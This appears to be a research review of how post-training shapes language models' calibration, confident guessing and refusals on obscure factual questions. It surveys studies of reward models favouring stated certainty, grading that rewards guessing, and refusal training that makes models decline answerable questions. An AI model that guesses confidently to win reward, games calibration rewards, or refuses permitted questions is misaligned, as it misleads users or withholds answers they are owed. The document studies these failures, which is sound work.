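This can distort answer probabilities even if every rating is fair. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, there is a 60% chance that someone was born in one city and a 40% chance that they were born in another. Pretraining rewards the model for matching those probabilities. But if a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model gets the highest average reward by always naming the likelier city. The probability it gives that city moves toward 100%, even though the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Developers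 usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, so the change is smaller in practice.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is the best-known example. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's plots of its calibration on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also gives the average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after post-training, so accuracy did not fall overall.

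*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, which suggests that the miscalibration arises during DPO.

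Later chat models are also poorly calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.21 for GPT-4o, and 0.25 on medical questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised examples and DPO. Correcting GPT-4o's confidence with a base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's error to 0.07, which suggests that the base model's confidence still matched the difficulty of the questions more closely.

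By contrast, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that, after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more question sets than it worsened on. That fine-tuning relied mainly on sample answers, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence from Mistral that preference training harms calibration more. Outside researchers generally can't compare the largest models of 2026 with their base versions, because companies rarely release those versions.

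### A preference for sounding certain

Preference training can also change what a model says about its confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, reward models and preference data. They concluded that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and that training on human feedback is a major source of overconfident wording.

The researchers also asked nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models multiple-choice questions, usually prompting them to indicate how certain they were. The models used expressions such as "I'm certain" in 20% of responses and hedged in 14%. Of the answers that sounded certain, 47% were wrong. In a separate test, 25 people decided whether to rely on an answer after seeing only its opening words. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about 90% of the time, as often as on openings that claimed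 certainty, so a model can mislead people without claiming to be certain.

A preference for unhedged answers is reasonable when the subject is familiar, but it becomes a problem if a reward model learns from familiar subjects to penalize hedging on obscure ones too.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models more directly by adding a confidence score from 0 to 10 to responses that people had already ranked. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even if people had ranked that response as the worse of a pair. Reward models also preferred the worse response much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better response had a low one.

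On common-sense questions, two models with only supervised fine-tuning reported a wide range of confidence, while versions with further preference training mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale.

The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B show a lower calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons. One reason is that accuracy often rose, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Mistral 7B, the changes were small and went in both directions. There is therefore stronger evidence that reward models favor high stated confidence than that this preference increases overconfidence overall.

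Reward models may also make mistakes specifically about obscure subjects. Kang and colleagues trained one on factual accuracy scores for biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, some of which contained facts the reward model could not check. It greatly overestimated the accuracy of responses about unfamiliar people and films. Training an assistant with such a reward model can reinforce invented details about unfamiliar subjects.

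### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training largely because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that declines. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for declining, and the other, WildBench, could give partial credit.

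Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for answers held at 80% and 60% confidence, assuming that the confidence is accurate:

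| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer held at 80% | Answer held at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the model should give an answer it is 80% confident in and decline to give one it is 60% confident in. The paper lists the penalty for a wrong answer at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. The AA-Omniscience scoring rule corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

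Kang and colleagues showed experimentally that such incentives can work during training. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options earned −1.75 points on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if declining also scored −3, but declined more often if declining scored 0.

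It is less certain that public tests have this effect on commercial models. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but they don't measure how much test scores influence how developers train their models. Developers can also choose to accept lower scores. Anthropic seems to have done this with Claude Opus 4.8, whose more frequent refusals probably lowered its accuracy in Li's test.

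Researchers have already built tests that penalize made-up answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing, so they want the prominent ones to change. They also doubt that giving models a search engine will solve the problem, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than declining to answer.

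The argument explains why models answer instead of declining, but it is a weaker explanation of why their answers sound certain. Grading like PopQA's discourages declining but not hedging, since "possibly Sarajevo" earns as much as "Sarajevo". The preferences of raters and reward models are a more likely reason for the missing hedges.

### Why a general push toward confidence affects the tail most

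Preference training and grading apply to every subject, so they should make models overconfident about famous and obscure entities alike. But the same push toward confidence produces a larger error where accuracy is low. Suppose post-training moves every answer's probability halfway to 1.0. A well-calibrated probability of 0.9 for a fact about a famous person becomes 0.95, which is 0.05 too high. A well-calibrated 0.2 for a fact about an obscure person becomes 0.6, which is 0.4 too high.

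Ni and colleagues found a large gap between confidence and accuracy on obscure entities. A general push toward confidence, training on unfamiliar examples, or models' tendency to name famous places could each produce that gap. It therefore doesn't prove that something about obscure names makes models overconfident.

Researchers could separate these causes by testing the base and post-trained versions of one model on the same questions, sorted by the popularity of the entity. If post-training is mainly responsible, the base model's confidence should fall about as much as its accuracy on more obscure entities, while the post-trained model's confidence should stay high. If the base model is already overconfident about obscure entities, part of the problem comes from pretraining, even if the base model is well calibrated on average.

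## Which post-training methods make models decline what they do not know?

The two main ways to teach a model to decline are fine-tuning it on questions labeled by how often it answers them correctly, and reinforcement learning with a reward that scores declining above a wrong guess. Both methods greatly reduce wrong answers to general factual questions, but they also make models decline some questions they could have answered. The main results average over all questions, so it is unproven whether either method works as well for obscure entities.

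### Labeling questions by the model's own answers

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used the common recipe on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with about 79,000 training questions from TriviaQA:

1. Ask the model each question ten times and count the right answers.
2. Label the question known if the count reaches a chosen threshold, and unknown otherwise.
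3. Fine-tune the model to give one of its own right answers to each known question and a fixed refusal to each unknown one.

The model itself generates the training answers, so they introduce no new facts. This avoids one way that fine-tuning can encourage guessing.

Suppose the model names Florence as Dante's birthplace in nine of ten attempts and Sarajevo as Sokolović's in three of ten. The threshold then determines what it learns to do with each question:

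| Right answers needed to count as known | Dante (9 of 10) | Sokolović (3 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Answer | Answer |
| 5 of 10 | Answer | Decline |
| 10 of 10 | Decline | Decline |

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to decline questions that it answered correctly less often than a set threshold. The lowest threshold they used meant training the model to answer some questions it usually got wrong, and the highest meant training it to decline some it nearly always got right. As they raised the threshold, the trained model declined more questions and gave fewer right answers. They also trained one model on the labels from every threshold, adding an instruction to each example that stated how cautious to be, so that a user could change the model's caution without retraining it.

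### The first methods, from 2023 and 2024

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) checked one answer from the model to each question. They then trained the model on the right answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. This taught models to flag doubtful answers, which a program could then discard. Later versions often replace the answer with a refusal, as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does for models that consult retrieved documents.

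The researchers tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured *average precision*, which is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. On factual questions from domains absent from training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% with R-Tuning and 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with R-Tuning (74.6% against 78.1%). On three sets of unanswerable questions, some of them about made-up concepts, the R-Tuning models declined 87–99% of the time, compared with at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Like tests with only fabricated entities, these sets can't be used to tell whether a model declines too often.

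Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured both kinds of mistake. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and counted a question as known if at least one of ten answers was right. The table shows how often the model declined new questions that it couldn't answer and new questions that it had answered correctly before training:

| Method | Declined, of questions it couldn't answer | Declined, of questions it used to get right |
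|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows declining, no training | 34% | 13% |
| Answer or refusal, by threshold | 48% | 10% |
| Same, with confidence stated in words | 59% | 11% |
| One training example for each sampled answer | 68% | 16% |

The last method needs no threshold. For the Sokolović question, the training set would contain three examples that answer "Sarajevo" and seven that decline, so the model can learn how reliable its answers are. With this method, the model declined more unanswerable questions than with the other methods, but also more questions that it used to get right.

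In their main test, Cheng and colleagues used the strictest threshold, labeling a question known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B answered only 35% of the test questions, and 83% of those answers were right. But it declined about 43% of the questions labeled known. Further training with DPO, which favored right answers over refusals on known questions and refusals over wrong answers on unknown ones, recovered much of this loss. Correct answers rose from 29% to 39% of all questions, while correct refusals of unknown questions fell from 46% to 39%.

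The study's overall score counts both correct answers and refusals of unknown questions. It was 67% with a prompt that allowed refusals, 75% with fine-tuning and 78% with DPO. The score favors cautious models, because refusing a question that the model gets right nine times in ten still counts as a success. On Natural Questions, which the researchers did not use for training, the best method scored 72%, while a model that declined every question would have scored 75%, because that share of the questions counted as unknown.

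Meta used a similar procedure for Llama 3. In the "knowledge probe" described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), developers took a passage from the pretraining text and sampled the model's answers to a question about it. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they had Llama 3 write a refusal to use in training. Meta's stated principle was that post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. This may be one reason Llama 3.1 8B declined most questions about unknown entities in Ferrando and colleagues' tests, though other parts of its training could also explain it.

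### Rewards that make a bad guess costly

In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a question several times, a grader scores each response, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. What the model learns therefore depends on how the grader scores a refusal. This method doesn't require labels for which questions the model can answer.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model is right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so declining is better. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward that gave −1 for declining as well. Under that reward, guessing earns −0.4 on average and declining earns −1, so guessing is better.

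The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward for the same question. Suppose ten responses to the Sokolović question include three right answers, six wrong ones and one refusal. The average reward is −0.3, so the refusal is above average and becomes more probable, as do the right answers. If ten responses to the Dante question include nine right answers and one refusal, the average is 0.9 and the refusal becomes less probable. The algorithm can only reinforce refusals that the model produces, so a model that never declines would first need a prompt or some examples to get it to do so.

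The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average results when the models answered from memory. The figures for declined questions are what remains after right and wrong answers:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32% / 53% / 15% | 23% / 61% / 16% |
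| Fine-tuning on right answers | 25% / 75% / 0% | 21% / 79% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 20% / 34% / 47% | 10% / 11% / 79% |
| Two-way reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 29% / 71% / 1% |
| Three-way reward | 31% / 21% / 49% | 19% / 13% / 69% |

With the three-way reward, Llama gave less than half as many wrong answers as before, and its share of right answers fell by only about one percentage point. R-Tuning made it decline about as often, but its share of right answers fell by 12 points, so its refusals were much less accurate. The comparison may understate what labeled examples can do, because this version of R-Tuning counted a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The model therefore learned to answer many questions that it nearly always got wrong.

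The two-way reward, which trains for accuracy alone, produced the most correct answers (37% for Llama) but eliminated refusals. Accuracy was about 6 points lower with the three-way reward.

Changing the reward for declining has much the same effect as changing the labeling threshold. If declining earns *d* points, answering is better only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *d*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt:

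| Points for declining | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

A model with a 30% chance of being right should guess under the first reward and decline under the other two.

The grader matters as much as the reward. When the researchers replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A rule-based grader probably rejects some right answers because of their wording. If that pushes a model's measured accuracy below 50%, declining is the better choice even on questions it can answer.

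### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right, which leaves the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with a method called RLCR. Its reward is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence *q*:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward depends on the confidence the model states:

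| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 × (1 − 0.49) − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.3 × (1 − 0.01) − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27 |

A model with a 30% chance of being right does best by stating 30% confidence when the reward also scores its stated confidence. With a reward for correctness alone, it would average 0.3 whatever confidence it stated, so overconfidence would not lower its reward.

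The two parts of the reward could conflict, since a model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that under RLCR this never earns more than answering honestly, because an honest answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average and a deliberate error earns 0. A similar reward works with any scoring rule that favors honest confidence and limits the size of the penalty. A logarithmic penalty has no limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the deliberate error. SaySelf, an earlier method, rewards only calibration, using a formula that Wei and colleagues give as 1 − 2(*c* − *q*)². Under that formula, the same honest answer earns 0.58 on average and the deliberate error earns 1.

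RLCR does not train a model to decline, because even an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns a reward slightly above zero on average. To withhold such answers, a separate program would have to discard those with low stated confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which pairs each question with paragraphs of evidence. RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning gave similar accuracy (62% and 63%), but calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning. On six other question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the average calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the base model. The AUROC of the model's confidence on those sets was 0.68 with RLCR and 0.50 with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is no better than chance.

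An error of 0.21 is still large, and the average includes math and science questions, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the model was about obscure facts. The training may also have taught the model to check whether the evidence in a prompt is complete, because the researchers created uncertainty by removing one or both relevant paragraphs from many prompts. That skill doesn't help with a question such as "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?", which comes with no evidence to check.

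### Training a steering effect into the weights

Steering a model toward refusal requires changing its hidden state each time it runs. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) introduces a way to make the effect permanent. CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning) trains a small part of the network to reproduce what steering would do. For example, suppose steering would change a simplified, two-number hidden state from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8) when the model receives an unfamiliar question. Training adjusts the small part until the model produces (2.6, 1.8) without steering.

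The paper reports that CASAL substantially reduced made-up answers with over 30 times less computation and far fewer training examples than LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Made-up answers fell more when training moved the hidden states for known and unknown questions further apart. This fits the idea that CASAL strengthens an existing distinction, but the correlation doesn't show that the separation caused the refusals. CASAL also depends on how its developers separate known questions from unknown ones.

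### Which answerable questions models decline

Unnecessary refusals probably occur mainly on questions about obscure entities. Even when a model can answer a question about an obscure person, the question closely resembles those the model has learned to decline, unlike a question about Dante.

Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They tested their models on 1,000 questions that the original model had generated and could answer, which presumably concern familiar subjects, and on a set of unambiguous questions from Google users. The model trained with one example per sampled answer declined 9% of the first set, and 24% of the questions in the second set that it used to get right. For the model that stated its confidence in words, the figures were 4% and 14%. The sets also differ in style and difficulty, so popularity may not fully explain the gap.

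An average can hide the loss of correct answers about obscure entities. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions about famous people and 20 of 100 about obscure ones. After training, it declines 5 of the 90 and 10 of the 20. It has lost only 14% of its right answers overall, but half of those about obscure people. The studies of refusal training report such averages. Breaking the results down by popularity or pretraining exposure would show whether the loss is concentrated among obscure entities.

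### Labels that go out of date

A label reflects whether a model could answer a question when its developers sampled its answers. If the model got the Sokolović question right three times in ten, the question may be labeled "unknown". If later training raised its accuracy to nine in ten, training on the old label would still teach it to decline.

Wei and colleagues found signs of this problem within a single training run. Before training, they labeled the questions the model had never answered correctly, then gave it an extra point for declining them. With the three-way reward, the extra point lowered the average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They suggest that the model's knowledge changed during training while the labels stayed fixed.

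DPO with a fixed set of preferences scored 6.8 points on CRAG. Collecting new preferences from the latest model after each round raised the score to 28.0 by the third round, but the score fell to 19.0 in the fourth. Reinforcement learning, which grades new responses throughout training, reached 37.2. Outdated data therefore seems to be part of the reason DPO scored low with fixed preferences, though it doesn't explain the drop in the fourth round.

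Labels also transfer poorly between models. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with labels based on answers from Mistral 7B, the share of all test questions that it knew but declined rose from 19% to 28%. With labels from Baichuan2 7B, it rose to 36%. Those sets of labels also contained more unknown questions, which makes any model decline more, so the mismatch in knowledge doesn't explain the whole increase.

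### Learning the wrong reason to decline

A model can learn to decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Suppose the training set has 100 questions about people with Bosnian names, and the model can answer 10 of them. Declining whenever a name looks Bosnian matches 90 of the 100 labels, and that rule may be easier to learn than checking whether the model knows each person. A model that learned it would decline the Sokolović question even if it knew the answer. A similar rule based on topic could explain why Gemma-4-12B declines questions about people far more often than questions about cities.

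In the training data for Zhang and colleagues' R-Tuning study, questions labeled "unsure" had higher perplexity than those labeled "sure" in 13 of 15 comparisons. Unusual names raise perplexity, so a model could learn to decline when the wording of a question is hard to predict. This would often be correct for obscure entities, but the model would wrongly decline questions about an obscure person it knows about and wrongly answer when it doesn't know a fact about someone famous.

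When a model learns more, refusals that depend on an internal signal of familiarity may adjust automatically, but refusals that follow a rule about foreign names would not. Similarly, KEEN's score rose when Llama 2 learned about new entities.

Wei and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, suggests that refusal training on one subject can make a model decline questions it could answer in another. After a model was trained on factual questions with their version of R-Tuning, it declined 91% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also reduced accuracy, to 16%, so part of the drop came from the fine-tuning itself. The model trained with the three-way reward declined only 3% of the problems and got 85% right.

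Results for entities that a model can't have seen in training are encouraging but incomplete. Cheng and colleagues used ALCUNA, a set of questions about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones. Llama 2 7B declined 98% of these questions after fine-tuning, but it had declined 92% before fine-tuning when a prompt allowed it to. Yang and colleagues asked about scientific papers published after their model's training. The model trained with a simple threshold declined only 34% of the questions, while the one trained with an example for each sampled answer declined 86%.

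Declining was the right response to every question in both sets, so a model could do well by rejecting anything that looked like a technical paper or an artificial name. A test that asked about two obscure Bosnian actors, only one of whom the model knows about, would be harder to pass this way. The names would look similar, so the model would have to use what it knows to answer one question and decline the other.

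## Does reasoning before answering help a model notice what it does not know?

Reasoning makes some models' stated confidence more accurate, but it often makes them less likely to decline to answer. Most of the evidence comes from trivia questions or questions nobody could answer, so it bears only indirectly on obscure entities.

Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long passage, its *trace*, before it gives a final answer. When the model lacks a fact, writing a trace could plausibly expose the gap or produce a rationale for a guess. Asked where Zijah Sokolović was born, a model might write that it connects him with both Sarajevo and Belgrade and can't recall anything that settles the matter, which a one-line answer would hide. Or it might write that the name is Bosnian, that many Bosnian actors come from Sarajevo, and that he was therefore probably born there. That guess is correct,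 but the same reasoning would give Sarajevo for any Bosnian actor.

### Fewer refusals of unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some omit a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on opinion, concern unsolved problems or have answers that changed after the models' training. A small Llama model judged whether each response avoided a definite answer, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats and requests for clarification as abstention, as well as "I don't know".

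| Model | Right, on answerable questions | Abstained, on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 80% | 66% |

The first two pairs are the best comparisons because each reasoning model is a further-trained version of the ordinary one. In these pairs, abstention fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, while accuracy rose slightly.

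The test method may explain part of this loss. The researchers gave the two open reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens for the reasoning trace, then added the words "Final Answer" to obtain a response. That cue could discourage a model from declining to answer. The researchers describe the cue only for the open models. OpenAI's o1 abstained just 3 points less than GPT-4o, though those two models may differ in other ways.

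When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on math problems rose, but it did not abstain more often on one set of unanswerable problems, and it abstained less often on another. The results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

None of the 20 sets contains factual questions about real but little-known entities. The closest is ALCUNA, whose questions here are about real and fictional species. The prompt lists properties of related species, and the model has to notice when the list isn't enough to answer the question. A careful reader can also notice when a question leaves out a needed fact, such as the dog's weight. But the question about Sokolović's birthplace leaves out nothing, so the only gap a model can find is in its own memory.

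### Training that never rewards "I don't know"

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why models become less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small open models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition math problems. The prompt invited the models to answer "I don't know", but only correct answers earned a reward. One version of Qwen2.5 7B declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterward.

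The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by versions that have no solution, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two kinds of training:

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Right, ordinary word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
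| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because training on math alone changed how they responded to factual questions. But the only answerable questions in the test were mathematical. Nobody can answer its factual questions, one of which asks where all aliens are located, so a model that declined all of them would have scored 100%. The results don't show whether Qwen2.5 7B Instruct would still answer a factual question that has an answer, such as where Dante was born. Wei and colleagues saw refusals spread too far in the other direction, when training a model to decline factual questions made it decline most math problems too.

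Under the new reward, a model scores higher by declining some solvable problems that are too hard for it. Suppose a model can't tell which 10% of the problems have no solution. Declining earns 0.1 points on average, and answering earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving a solvable problem, so declining is better whenever that chance is below about 11%.

### More accurate stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary versions of the same models in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. They tested six reasoning models, and most of the models compared had about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, before giving an answer and one of ten confidence grades.

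Two of the six sets test factual recall, where reasoning made little difference to accuracy on trivia and often lowered it on Google users' questions:

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Google users' questions: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72% / 0.13 / 0.77 | 52% / 0.30 / 0.72 |
| R1 Distill Qwen (reasoning) | 73% / 0.04 / 0.78 | 49% / 0.20 / 0.75 |
| GLM-4 | 81% / 0.08 / 0.68 | 64% / 0.25 / 0.64 |
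| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82% / 0.03 / 0.78 | 57% / 0.21 / 0.72 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 72% / 0.13 / 0.75 | 51% / 0.30 / 0.72 |
| EXAONE Deep (reasoning) | 69% / 0.10 / 0.76 | 45% / 0.29 / 0.74 |

The count of 33 may be slightly off. The paper reports identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every set it tabulates, which looks like a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues tested which part of a reasoning trace helps by having GPT-4.1 edit traces from R1 Distill Qwen, then asking R1 Distill Qwen again for its answer and confidence. Removing the model's discussion of its own confidence had little effect. Removing the passages where it considered alternatives or changed course raised the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no trace.

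This supports the first expectation, that reasoning can help a model recall conflicting memories. In one trace, the model's answer stayed the same throughout: Cleisthenes, the Athenian statesman. Its confidence rose when it recalled another fact about him, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. But a model needs some memories for this to work. It may recall neither a supporting fact nor a rival answer for an entity it has barely encountered.

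The study doesn't sort questions by popularity, and the benefit seems to shrink where accuracy is low. R1 Distill Qwen seldom reported confidence below 55%, so it would be badly overconfident on any group of questions it got right only 20% of the time. Its calibration error was also about five times as large on the harder factual set as on TriviaQA.

Not every kind of reasoning training makes a model's stated confidence more reliable. After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary reinforcement learning, its confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance on new kinds of question. Model size may also matter, since Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models over non-reasoning models grew with size.

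### Better confidence with more wrong answers

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Yoon and colleagues required an answer to every question and measured the model's confidence in it. Kirichenko and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, measured whether a model answered at all. A model can judge more accurately how likely it is to be right and still answer when it is probably wrong.

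Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions about obscure people, with or without reasoning training:

| | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 30 | 5 |
| Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | 50 | 75 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 29% | 21% |
| Average stated confidence | 95% | 65% |
| Overconfidence | 66 points | 44 points |

In this invented example, the reasoning version is better calibrated but gives 25 more wrong answers. A program that reads the model's confidence could discard many of them, but a user who sees only the answers is worse off.

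### Whether doubt in the trace reaches the answer

A trace can contain a great deal of hesitation, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* examines whether it corresponds to anything inside the model. The study adapts Yona and colleagues' comparison of wording with confidence to traces, scoring each step separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rates how decisive a step sounds, and the researchers compare that rating with three measures of internal confidence:

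- One combines the token probabilities in a step with information from hidden states, and carries over some of the confidence from earlier steps.
- Another uses only the probabilities of the *k* likeliest tokens at each position.
- The third generates ten new continuations from the start of a step and takes the share that agree with the original.

The token-based measure is

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

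which is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other candidates then have very negative logarithms. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7. The researchers average this over a step and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The study covered seven models, including the full DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a distilled 8-billion-parameter model, on math, science, law, multi-step puzzles and expert questions. None of the question sets focuses on recalling facts about entities. Decisiveness correlated only weakly to moderately with internal confidence at individual steps, from 0.16 for the resampling measure to 0.45 for the token-based one.

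The clearest evidence about reasoning training comes from tests of two small models before and after it. On graduate-level questions, the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's steps fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its internal confidence rose slightly on both reported measures. Qwen2.5 7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one confidence measure rose from 0.91 to 0.93 and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The researchers conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution match their uncertainty.

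These measures may overstate the mismatch. A step such as "Wait, let me check that again" can consist of highly predictable words, which would give it high token-based confidence even if the model is unsure of the fact it is checking. The prompts from *MetaFaith* that helped ordinary models hedge more appropriately made almost no difference to these scores.

Because the study averages over steps, it doesn't test whether doubt in a trace carries over to the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their judge found more expressions of uncertainty about unanswerable questions when it read the traces as well as the final responses, but the models still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable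 ones.

However, doubt in a reasoning trace is not a reliable reason to discard an answer. Treating it as one also flagged more questions that do have answers, particularly for s1.1, whose traces often contain "Wait" and self-criticism. A simpler remedy was a system prompt describing when to withhold a definite answer, which made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without many more unnecessary abstentions.

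### Questions about people

Evidence closer to obscure entities comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about publicly available facts about people. In its system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1 on PersonQA and SimpleQA. The last two columns are derived from the published rates of right and wrong answers, assuming that both are shares of all questions:

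| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Attempted | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 80% |

For every 100 questions on PersonQA, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, answering 12 more correctly and 17 more incorrectly. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and said that the cause needed more research.

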